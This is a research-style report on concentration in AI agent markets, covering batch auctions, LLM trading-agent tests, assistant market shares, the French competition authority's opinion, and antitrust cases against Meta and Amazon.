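The best field evidence comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange moved in the other direction. It ran auctions every five seconds from 2014 until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. It had been the only major market to run such auctions all day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that adverse selection, the money that firms making offers lose to better-informed or faster traders, rose substantially after the switch. Other trading costs fell, but this offset only part of the increase.

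This supports the theory, with some reservations. The switch came during the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, which makes its effects harder to isolate. Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds rather than a tenth of a second. Higher losses for the firms making offers do not show that fewer firms won the races, so it is still unclear whether batch auctions reduce concentration.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) interprets the evidence on such switches differently, crediting continuous trading with higher volume, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with an interest in keeping the present system, but its objection has some force, since investors care about their total costs and not only about losses in races. The point about volume is weaker, because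 Indriawan and colleagues think latency races probably caused the rise in trading volume in Taiwan.

Speed bumps, which delay incoming messages by a fraction of a second, are a milder remedy. Delaying every message equally doesn't change which one arrives first, so the same firm still wins. To protect an outdated offer, the exchange has to delay orders to trade but let cancellations through at once. But the firm that made the offer could then also withdraw it when an ordinary investor's order was already on the way. Aquilina and colleagues note that several exchanges have proposed speed bumps and that regulators have reached no broad consensus on them.

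Batching would also suit an online marketplace where AI agents tend to accept the first proposal, since most clients would hardly mind waiting a minute. But batching does little about advantages that don't depend on speed. Ethereum already gathers transactions into 12-second batches, and its builders are more concentrated than London's racing firms were. One builder gets the whole block, and bids differ mostly because of private transactions. Builders also kept racing within the 12 seconds. *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, an analysis of their bidding, describes how the leading builders moved closer to the relays, the services that pass bids to validators, to respond faster.

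Ethereum's next major upgrade includes a system known as ePBS, which moves the auction into Ethereum's own rules and removes the need to trust relays. The upgrade went live on one test network in October 2026, and the Ethereum Foundation has scheduled it for another on December 15. ePBS should make payments to validators more secure, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce Titan's dominance, because the highest bid still wins everything.

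Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated ePBS in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* and found that the Gini coefficient for profits rose from 0.17 without the system to 0.84 with it. In their comparison case, randomly chosen validators build their own blocks and there is no builders' auction. The result therefore suggests that such auctions concentrate profits, which Ethereum's experience already shows, but it doesn't show what will change when the existing auction moves into the protocol.

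Other proposals address private order flow directly. *Boost+* (2026) describes an auction meant to end exclusive deals and admit any builder, while still rewarding builders with better algorithms. Rosenmayr and Samadi discuss another idea, in which relays would add to the winning block any compatible transactions that only a losing builder had. If the losing builder were paid for them, a slightly lower bid would no longer be worthless, and searchers would have less reason to choose the builder most likely to win. Both plans need searchers to cooperate, and searchers value secrecy, refunds and control over exactly where their trades go. BuilderNet lost valuable transactions because it met those demands less well than Titan did.

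### Language models as traders

Since late 2025, researchers have also tested AI agents built on language models in financial markets, and so far the agents have shown little skill that could lead to concentration. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a record kept by the laboratory that built the systems, describes the largest test with real money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded users' own ether for 12 highly speculative tokens. All ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B, which the system called about every 14 minutes for each agent. As a group, the agents showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. Neither did a second group, which traded with mostly simulated money from June to August and lost some of it.

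Because the first group's agents all used the same model, the test could not show whether a better model would outperform the others. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest between different models, which began trading US stocks at live prices in November 2025 with $10,000 of simulated money each. Models that could explain financial concepts well often failed to trade profitably.

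*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared six agents by replaying historical prices and news. Some runs hid names and dates so that the models couldn't rely on remembering what had happened. Some of the agents beat a fund that tracks the US market, but their returns came from holding stocks (beta), not from skill at trading them (alpha). They sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. They also earned as much without news headlines as with them. The stocks were those of today's 56 largest US companies, which had grown this large by doing well, so even a poor trader would have looked good.

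A single one-year run was too short to tell most of the models apart, so an owner who copies whichever agent earned the most last year will often copy a lucky one, and luck does not carry over to the copies. It is much harder to tell a good trading agent from a lucky one than to tell whether code works, so selection by profit should be slower and less accurate in trading than in most paid work.

These agents all used public prices and published news, which every rival could use too. The replay study recommends that owners supply the trading advantage themselves and use the agent to execute it. An owner with private information or exclusive access to orders could do this even with a rented model.

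## Who supplies AI agents: market shares and barriers to expansion

Few companies rent out leading models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The figure is weaker evidence about agents than it seems.

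### What the 84% counts

The authority uses "agent" broadly to include chatbots, which may only answer questions. When it published the opinion, no company offered the French public an agent that could complete a purchase by itself. The authority took the figure from a news article about data from Sensor Tower, which estimates app and website use. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) measures market share by unique users across mobile apps and the web, not by revenue.

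Gizmodo's *ChatGPT reportedly has less than half of the AI assistant market* lists the three leaders' shares, which add up to 84.4% and match the authority's figure. The user numbers come from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

| Assistant | Supplier | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
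| Gemini | Google | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 245 million | 10.3% |
| All others | various | about 370 million | 15.6% |

Dividing any leader's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower adds up the users of every assistant and counts someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI each had less than 5%, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies*. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100, which makes the market highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines.

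Market shares differ under other measures. By time spent in mobile apps, the top three in early 2026 were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, with nearly 90% between them. Claude drops out of the top three partly because many people use it on the web. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that the average user spends about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Multiplying these averages by the number of users gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the three assistants' total time, compared with 55% of their users. Google also reports more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini, much higher than Sensor Tower's count. Using Google's figure, Gemini's share of users would be 34% and ChatGPT's 42%.

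All of these figures measure consumer use. A developer who runs a dozen coding agents all day counts no more than a student who asks one free question a month, and an owner whose agents reach a model through its programming interface (API) probably isn't counted at all. The figures also don't show which models run inside other companies' products. Perplexity, for instance, uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but its users are counted as Perplexity's. The 84% is good evidence that a few companies serve most consumers, but weak evidence of who supplies the agents that bid for paid work.

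### How the shares have moved

ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Gemini had been catching up since at least the previous summer. ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* reports that Gemini's monthly users grew by 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew by about 6%, to 810 million. According to Huang, Claude's users grew by 452% over the year to May 2026, which implies that it had only about 44 million a year earlier. Claude's US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14%.

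ChatGPT didn't shrink. It gained almost 300 million users between November and May, but it lost share because its rivals grew faster.

A longer series shows concentration rising. *State of Mobile 2026 report shows AI chatbot search and assistant growth* reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek accounted for almost 50% of AI app downloads in 2025, up from 21% in 2023. The category includes any app that uses AI for creative or generative tasks, so part of the rise may come from general assistants displacing specialised apps. The data also leave out most Chinese app stores. Still, both trends can be real, since users seem to have moved to a few suppliers while the leader of them has been losing share.

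### Easy to enter, hard to expand

A company can launch an agent without training a model. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models from various developers, and Google's Model Garden offers more than 200. Even Amazon and Apple, which can afford to train their own, use other companies' models in some products. The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that entering the market for agents is easier than entering the market for models, and that expanding afterwards is harder than entering.

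A newcomer that rents a model depends on a supplier that is often also a competitor. The supplier can raise its price or change the model, and its terms may forbid customers from using the model's output to build a rival. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from its two most powerful models, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

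A newcomer can reduce this dependence by using several models or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The authority found that the best open-weight models were approaching the leading proprietary models and often surpassed older versions of those models. But it doubts that open-weight models will always be good enough to keep a company competitive.

Expansion brings a different cost, that of inference (running the model to produce answers). The authority cites an estimate by the consulting firm EY that a response cost 4 cents in 2023 and that an agent's multi-step task costs $1.20 in 2026. The second figure is higher because agents do more work per request, even though the same work has become much cheaper. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the original model behind ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million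 tokens in late 2022 to 7 cents two years later. A newcomer can now match an old agent at very little cost, but customers will compare its agent with the latest ones.

Inference is a barrier to expansion because it is hard to finance. Its cost rises roughly in line with use, so a large supplier doesn't automatically pay less per answer than a small one. But most consumers use free versions, and a supplier that gains a million free users has to pay for their computing long before they bring in any money. Google can cover this from its other businesses. Anthropic has rented computing power from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, to raise its customers' usage limits. Much of the cost of complying with regulations, by contrast, is fixed, so compliance is a proportionally smaller burden for a larger company.

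### What keeps users where they are

Most of the authority's evidence on the other barriers comes from about forty responses to a public consultation, many from companies with a stake in the answer. The opinion describes how each barrier works but doesn't measure how strong it is. Research on older markets gives some idea of how strong these barriers can be.

All the respondents stressed the importance of access to users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users.

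The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested such defaults in web search in an experiment with US computer users, published in 2025. When they required Google users to choose a search engine, Microsoft's Bing gained only about one percentage point of market share. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. When they changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back. Defaults seem to work more by keeping people from noticing or trying the alternative than by making it hard to switch. This effect should be weaker for AI assistants as long as people keep trying new ones, which they can do for free.

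User data, such as signs of whether an answer helped, could also entrench a leader. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which better agents attract more users, whose data then helps improve the agents. The size of this effect is disputed. Allcott and colleagues also studied Bing's search records and estimated that giving Microsoft all of Google's data on searches and clicks might have only a limited effect on market shares. But Bing already had a lot of data, and a small newcomer might gain more. The Autorité de la concurrence considers the data barrier high for general-purpose agents and those that report news, which also benefit from having their own search engine and paid deals with publishers. It considers the barrier lower for business agents, whose usefulness depends mainly on the client's own files.

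Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, are strong in social media. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if their fellow students stayed on it. But the students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included, which indicates that many used TikTok largely because the others did.

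The authority finds no direct network effects for AI agents, because nobody gains directly when a friend starts using ChatGPT, but it does see indirect ones. Companies such as Spotify and Booking.com have built small apps that run inside ChatGPT, and a large audience attracts more of them. Advertising could have a similar effect, because more users attract more advertisers, whose money pays for a better free service. OpenAI began testing advertisements in early 2026, and Huang reports that the number shown grew more than sevenfold between March and May. But the price of a thousand views had fallen from $60 to $25 by April, so it is too early to tell how much money the advertisements will bring in.

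Stored history is the barrier most specific to agents. An agent that remembers a user's projects and preferences gives better answers, and the user loses that memory by leaving. Bank loans offer a rough precedent, since a borrower's current bank has information that a new bank would have to gather. Moshe Kim and colleagues estimated in 2003 that switching banks in Norway cost the equivalent of 4.1% of the loan, about a third of the average interest rate.

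Suppliers have made switching assistants somewhat easier. In March 2026, Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant, requesting the information it has about them. Users then copy the answer into Claude. Google soon offered a similar tool for Gemini. This works for a single move but doesn't keep two assistants up to date, and the old supplier could instruct its assistant to refuse. A business also has to retrain staff, connect the new agent to its software and perhaps wait for a multi-year contract to end.

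Many people avoid the problem by using several assistants at once, which is one reason the authority stops short of calling users locked in. Using several may become less common as chatbots turn into agents, because giving two agents access to one's email, calendar and bank account is more trouble and riskier than asking two chatbots the same question.

### Capability or distribution?

The three suppliers with the most users also had the top-ranked models in July 2026, which is consistent with users choosing on capability. But capability explains which suppliers lead better than it explains their order. The authority cites Stanford research showing that OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023 and that Google, Anthropic and others have since narrowed it. ChatGPT still has more than four times as many users as Claude, a gap far larger than any recent difference between their models. Much of that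 gap probably reflects a head start, since ChatGPT arrived in France in November 2022 and Google's assistant in July 2023.

Gemini's rise seems to owe something to both a better model and Google's existing distribution. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose in late November 2025, after Google released the Gemini 3 model. Google already had Android, so preinstallation alone doesn't explain the timing. Huang credits Android and Google's other services for Gemini's steadier spread across Europe, the US, Japan and South Korea. The better model may have given people a reason to use an assistant that was already available to them.

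Claude's downloads jumped in early 2026 during a protest against OpenAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Anthropic had declined its own partnership with the Pentagon. ChatGPT uninstalls peaked at about 200% above their average, and Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but by a much smaller margin than before. The episode shows that many consumers can switch assistants within days when they have a reason to.

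Distribution through popular products also sometimes fails to bring in users. Apple built ChatGPT into Siri under a 2024 deal, but the French press reported that OpenAI was disappointed because the feature was not prominent enough to attract the expected users. Sensor Tower puts Meta AI's market share below 5% despite its place in WhatsApp. However, Sensor Tower counts visitors to assistants' apps and websites, so it probably misses people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Copilot inside Word, and its figures may leave out much of the effect of distribution.

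Nobody has measured how much of the concentration comes from each cause. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people different default assistants, as Allcott and colleagues did with search engines. A supplier probably needs a model close to the best to reach the leading group, and an early start and access to users probably account for most of the differences in market share within that group. If so, a slightly better model would not be enough to take the whole market, and a leader could stay ahead for some time after its model stopped being the best.

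### Could agents weaken the platforms?

Agents could also reduce concentration, at least among the businesses they deal with. Shahidi and colleagues argue that online platforms profit because people have limited time to search and compare. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes, negotiate with all the sellers in parallel and watch prices for months. If agents send customers to the best offer wherever it is, a shop gains less from being the first place people look.

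Whether an AI agent makes it easier for shoppers to leave a platform depends on who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. An agent that a shopper brings carries their preferences from Amazon to Walmart and makes it easier to leave either. A bowling-shoe agent may work better on its own site because it has privileged access to data there, but it can steer shoppers toward what the platform wants to sell and give them another reason to stay.

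The argument also requires platforms to let outside agents in, and they may prefer not to. Huang reports that Walmart and Target, which cooperate with AI assistants, get more than 1.5% of their visits from them. Amazon gets a smaller share because it limits the programs that read its pages and keeps a more closed system. It has its own shopping agent instead.

Users' agents must also be hard to manipulate. Common sales tactics usually misled the agents that Li and colleagues tested, although Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to resist advertising and nudges. Shahidi and colleagues also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to do so. Sellers can respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare.

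Even if all these conditions hold, much of the platforms' power may pass to the agents' suppliers. An agent with data on its user's tastes in every shop makes it easy to leave any one shop but harder to leave the agent. The supplier then influences which shops the user sees.

In an experiment, the Autorité de la concurrence put 350 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs, covering electronics, household appliances, hotels and transport. For electronics and appliances, it added 200 follow-up questions asking for specific offers and prices. It recorded which websites the agents consulted and which they cited.

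ChatGPT and Gemini relied on very different sources, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 87.4% of the initial questions but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers. Gemini's most frequent source was YouTube, at 19.4%. When asked for specific offers, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87.0% of the time and the retailer Cdiscount 62.5%. The ten most visited websites received 24% of all visits, so the agents did not rely on only a handful of sites overall. But Gemini might have been unlikely to find a seller missing from Idealo.

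The authority calls these results illustrative and not statistically significant. They cover ten days in May 2026, and the consumer versions of the two assistants may behave differently. The experiment also didn't test whether the recommended products were good or whether anyone would have bought them. It does show that shoppers can't tell from the citations where an agent's advice came from.

AI agents currently bring French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, though some respondents to the consultation expected that share to reach nearly 25% by 2030.

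### The six recommendations

The opinion accuses no company of breaking the law, and its recommendations are not binding. In brief, the authority's advice is to:

1. apply existing law fully, try guidelines before new rules, and make any new rules at EU level
2. watch large technology companies' investments in rival agent suppliers, whether users can really choose an agent other than the default, and how agents rank what they recommend
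3. protect fair access to distribution, especially the cloud marketplaces where companies rent models, which the European Commission might bring under the Digital Markets Act, its law on large platforms
4. help users compare agents, through education, consumer protection, technical testing and coordination among regulators
5. make rival agents work with large companies' services, and let users move to another agent without losing much information or functionality
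6. keep the technical standards for shopping agents open, so that no dominant company controls them

The second and third recommendations address access to users, the barrier that respondents stressed most. The fifth addresses stored history, but it is voluntary for suppliers. Anthropic and Google offered import tools when they were trying to win users from ChatGPT, but the suppliers with the most users have no such motive to make leaving easy.

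OpenAI and its partners launched a standard for purchases by AI agents in September 2025, and Google and its partners launched another in January 2026. PPC Land reports that four months after Google's launch, a scan of more than 3 million websites found only 26 that used its standard. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have since joined the council that steers Google's standard. This makes control by Google alone less likely, but smaller suppliers may still have to follow rules written by their largest competitors.

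## Antitrust: what the cases reach and what they leave alone

An owner whose agent takes 90% of a market by doing better work than its rivals has broken no antitrust law in the US, and probably none in the EU. Both systems forbid companies to shut out rivals, to collude, or to merge in ways that harm competition, but neither forbids a large market share. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor, having been urged to compete, "must not be turned upon when he wins". The US Supreme Court built this idea into its monopolisation test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), which distinguishes deliberately gaining or keeping monopoly power from growing through a superior product, business skill or historic accident. The test therefore also protects an owner whose agent wins by luck, like the winning colour in a Pólya urn.

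Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the article is not meant to stop a company from becoming dominant on its merits, or to keep less efficient rivals in business. Once a company is dominant, EU law restricts its conduct more than US law does. EU law forbids it to charge unfair prices, however it became dominant, although the European Commission rarely brings such cases. In the US, a lawful monopolist may charge whatever buyers will pay.

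Bidding below cost to drive out rivals is harder to judge. US courts require proof that the bidder is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. EU courts don't require this if the company is dominant and its prices are below its average variable cost, which for an agent is mostly the cost of computing. A newcomer that works for free to build a record is unlikely to break either rule, because it isn't dominant.

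Winning purely on capability is thus mostly lawful, even when it ends in monopoly. In terms of the replicator model, antitrust affects how fast a lead fades but not how large it is. In the earlier example, an agent whose lead faded by 1% a week ended with 60% of the market, while one whose lead faded by 2% a week ended with 11%. If a leader has shut rivals out and so halved the speed at which they catch up, stopping the exclusion could make that much difference.

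### Meta, WhatsApp and rival assistants

On October 15, 2025, Meta closed WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. Its new terms for the WhatsApp Business API, the interface companies use to connect their own systems to WhatsApp, barred any company whose main service was an AI assistant, though a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Assistants already on WhatsApp had until January 15, 2026 to leave, after which only Meta AI would remain. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours restraint in antitrust, Meta said that the interface exists for businesses to communicate with customers and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources.

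Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for preinstalling Meta AI in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to its case and in December imposed interim measures (temporary orders during an investigation). The Commission opened its own case on December 4. Its February 2026 charges cover the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On March 4, Meta let rivals back into WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

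The Commission issued its order on June 9. To impose interim measures, it has to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026), Meta appears to have dominated consumer messaging apps in the area since at least January 2023 and to have abused that position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban.

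The words "previously opened" are legally important. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a first-time refusal is generally an abuse only if rivals cannot compete without the access. An authority can prove abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it had already granted. Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants. That may overstate what the Commission has to prove, because the Court of Justice held in a February 2025 case about Google's Android Auto that indispensability is not required when a dominant company developed its platform with outside users in mind.

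Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, free of charge. It has to keep them until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The order was the second of its kind under the EU's current procedural rules. The first, against the chipmaker Broadcom, dates from 2019, as PPC Land notes in *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

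Meta announced an appeal, complaining that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free. It also denies that the interface is a key way for chatbots to reach users, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures*. The Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected that argument, along with Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation continues, with no legal deadline. Meta has one encouraging precedent. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, a court suspended them within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

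Meta's complaint about OpenAI is somewhat convincing, since ChatGPT would survive without WhatsApp. The order matters more to small assistants such as Luzia and Zapia, which have no large distribution channel of their own.

The Commission is also restraining a company whose assistant, Meta AI, has a measured share of less than 5% of the market the Commission wants to protect. Meta is exposed because it dominates messaging. OpenAI, with 46% of assistant users, is not a target of this case, and the Commission's legal theory would not stop it from growing to 80% by having the assistant people prefer.

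### Shops that shut agents out

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its store by suing and by blocking them technically. The lawsuit concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks Comet's built-in agent to find something on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet launched that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to send the label that would have let Amazon identify its agent and easily block it.

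Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Perplexity has argued that Amazon was suppressing a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An agent that ignores sponsored listings would cost Amazon money, but the agents that Li and colleagues tested were mostly swayed by them.

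The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without permission. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's own servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's reading could also have exposed ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm thin. In a declaration, Amazon's expert identified only one security risk involving a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

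Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and lost on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). It then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon now alleges that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the Ninth Circuit. This is a sensible argument because the judges expressly left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control its agent closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers.

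The ruling is a narrow victory for agents. It stops Amazon from using an anti-hacking law against them, at least on the evidence so far, but does not require Amazon to admit any agent. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept.

Amazon soon blocked Muse, the agent of a much larger company, Meta. Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent available in its own app and on WhatsApp. Shopify, whose software runs many merchants' online stores, gave Meta access to its catalogue by default on September 8 and let merchants control that access, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported on September 20 in *Amazon blocks Meta’s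 Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

The two companies' incentives probably explain the difference. Shopify earns money when its merchants sell, wherever the customer comes from. Amazon also sells advertising to merchants, and those ads are worth less if shoppers never see its pages. It also has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which completes purchases on other retailers' websites. Gehan and McLaughlin reported in The Information that some small retailers objected because Amazon had listed their products without permission.

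An antitrust case against Amazon's block would be difficult. US law generally lets even a monopolist choose whom it deals with. The main exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), covers a company that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival for no good business reason. Amazon had no such arrangement with Perplexity or Meta. The Commission's theory against Meta would also fit poorly, because Amazon built its store for shoppers and merchants and did not open it to outside agents.

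Treating a platform more harshly for withdrawing access than for refusing it in the first place protects companies that have built a business on that platform. It also gives platforms a reason never to let outside agents in. If every large store admits only its own agent, several agents will survive, but shoppers in each store will be able to use only one.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

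The WhatsApp order is an access remedy, which reopens a channel on set terms. Interoperability goes further, because it requires rivals' products to keep working together as they change. Data portability lets users take their history with them, and a choice screen makes them pick a product instead of receiving a default. Separation, the most drastic remedy, requires a company to sell part of its business or run it independently.

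Two cases against the US telephone monopoly AT&T allow an unusually direct comparison of access with separation. AT&T settled the first in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents for free, but it kept its monopoly and its equipment business. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that other companies, mainly small and young ones, then produced more inventions building on those patents. There was no such increase in telecommunications equipment, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. In the second case, the government split up the company in 1984. Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later estimated that patenting in US telecommunications rose by 19%, thanks to companies unconnected with AT&T. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue took more than a decade to fall from about 90% to about half.

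An AI company with free access to a rival's technology could be in the same position as the equipment makers of 1956 if the rival still controls the channel to customers. The Meta order avoids that problem by opening the channel.

Portability has worked well for simple things, such as phone numbers. Since 2003, US mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they change carriers. Minjung Park estimated in 2011 that this lowered prices by about 7% on plans with many minutes, 5% on medium plans and 1% on the smallest. Unlike a phone number, which works equally well on any network, an agent's memory of its user may be much less useful to a different agent.

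Open banking is a closer precedent for agents. It lets bank customers share their account data with outside apps, which is roughly what Perplexity's users wanted from Amazon. Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial start-ups rose after governments adopted open banking policies. This suggests that entry became easier, but it does not show that large banks lost customers.

Choice screens have produced very different results. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues compared remedies that limited Google's control over search defaults on Android phones. Google lost the most share in Russia, less in Turkey and the least in Europe. Russia already had Yandex, a strong and well-known search engine. This agrees with Allcott and colleagues' US experiment, in which a required choice barely helped Bing. A choice screen for assistants might do better, since people already use several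 good ones, but it would do little for an unknown agent.

Remedies can also fail because nobody checks them. Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2009 to show Windows users a screen for choosing a browser, then left the screen out of an update for 14 months. About 15 million people never saw it, and the Commission fined the company €561 million in 2013.

US courts have begun to apply these tools to assistants. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. He prohibited exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The ban prevents Google from paying phone makers to carry only Gemini, but Google can still gain every user who prefers Gemini.

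### Does the Digital Markets Act cover agents?

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission designates, without requiring proof of abuse. Meta is a gatekeeper, but the Commission had to use ordinary antitrust law for WhatsApp because none of the Act's duties fitted the case. Steptoe gives the example of Article 7, which requires a gatekeeper to open its messaging service to rival ones but does not mention AI assistants.

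The Act required the Commission to review it by May 3, 2026. In its consultation, the Commission asked whether the Act deals adequately with AI and whether the list of covered services needs to change. The Commission was still gathering views when ICLE sent its comments to the French authority. After a review, the Commission can recommend covering a new kind of service, but adding one requires new legislation.

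ICLE describes the Act's present coverage as lopsided. The Act covers an AI feature inside a designated service. For instance, the Commission has opened a proceeding to specify how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android's features as its own AI services. But a stand-alone assistant may fall outside the Act, whatever its size.

For agents, this gap may be narrower than ICLE suggests. The Act's list already includes "virtual assistants", which it defines as software that handles requests and uses them to give access to other services or control devices. An agent that books hotels fits this definition rather well, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. The Act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search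 feature alone in 2025. The standard route to designation also requires a company to have met the user thresholds for three years. The Commission can act sooner after a market investigation, but if it waits the three years, a new agent could become dominant in the meantime.

### Act early or wait?

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants governments to act before a few companies control the agents people use. It makes this case in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), and Colville, a co-author, makes it more briefly in the essay *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). Every major AI company has released a personal agent for consumers since mid-2026. Google, Meta and Microsoft can connect theirs to products people already use, and Colville counts 29 such products at Google and 18 at Microsoft. A company that controlled most people's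 agents could charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers and set prices using what it knows about each buyer, and it would also influence which news people see. Colville thinks commercial pressure will "almost certainly" push a dominant supplier toward such behaviour.

ICLE warns that regulators are treating AI as a repeat of search and social media. It expects network effects to be weaker in AI than in those markets, as the French authority did. Private data may be losing its importance as datasets grow and synthetic data becomes common. One platform is unlikely to win everywhere, because new companies keep raising money and assistants are specialising. ICLE accepts that waiting too long can let harmful conduct take hold, but it sees an equal risk that early rules will suppress experiments.

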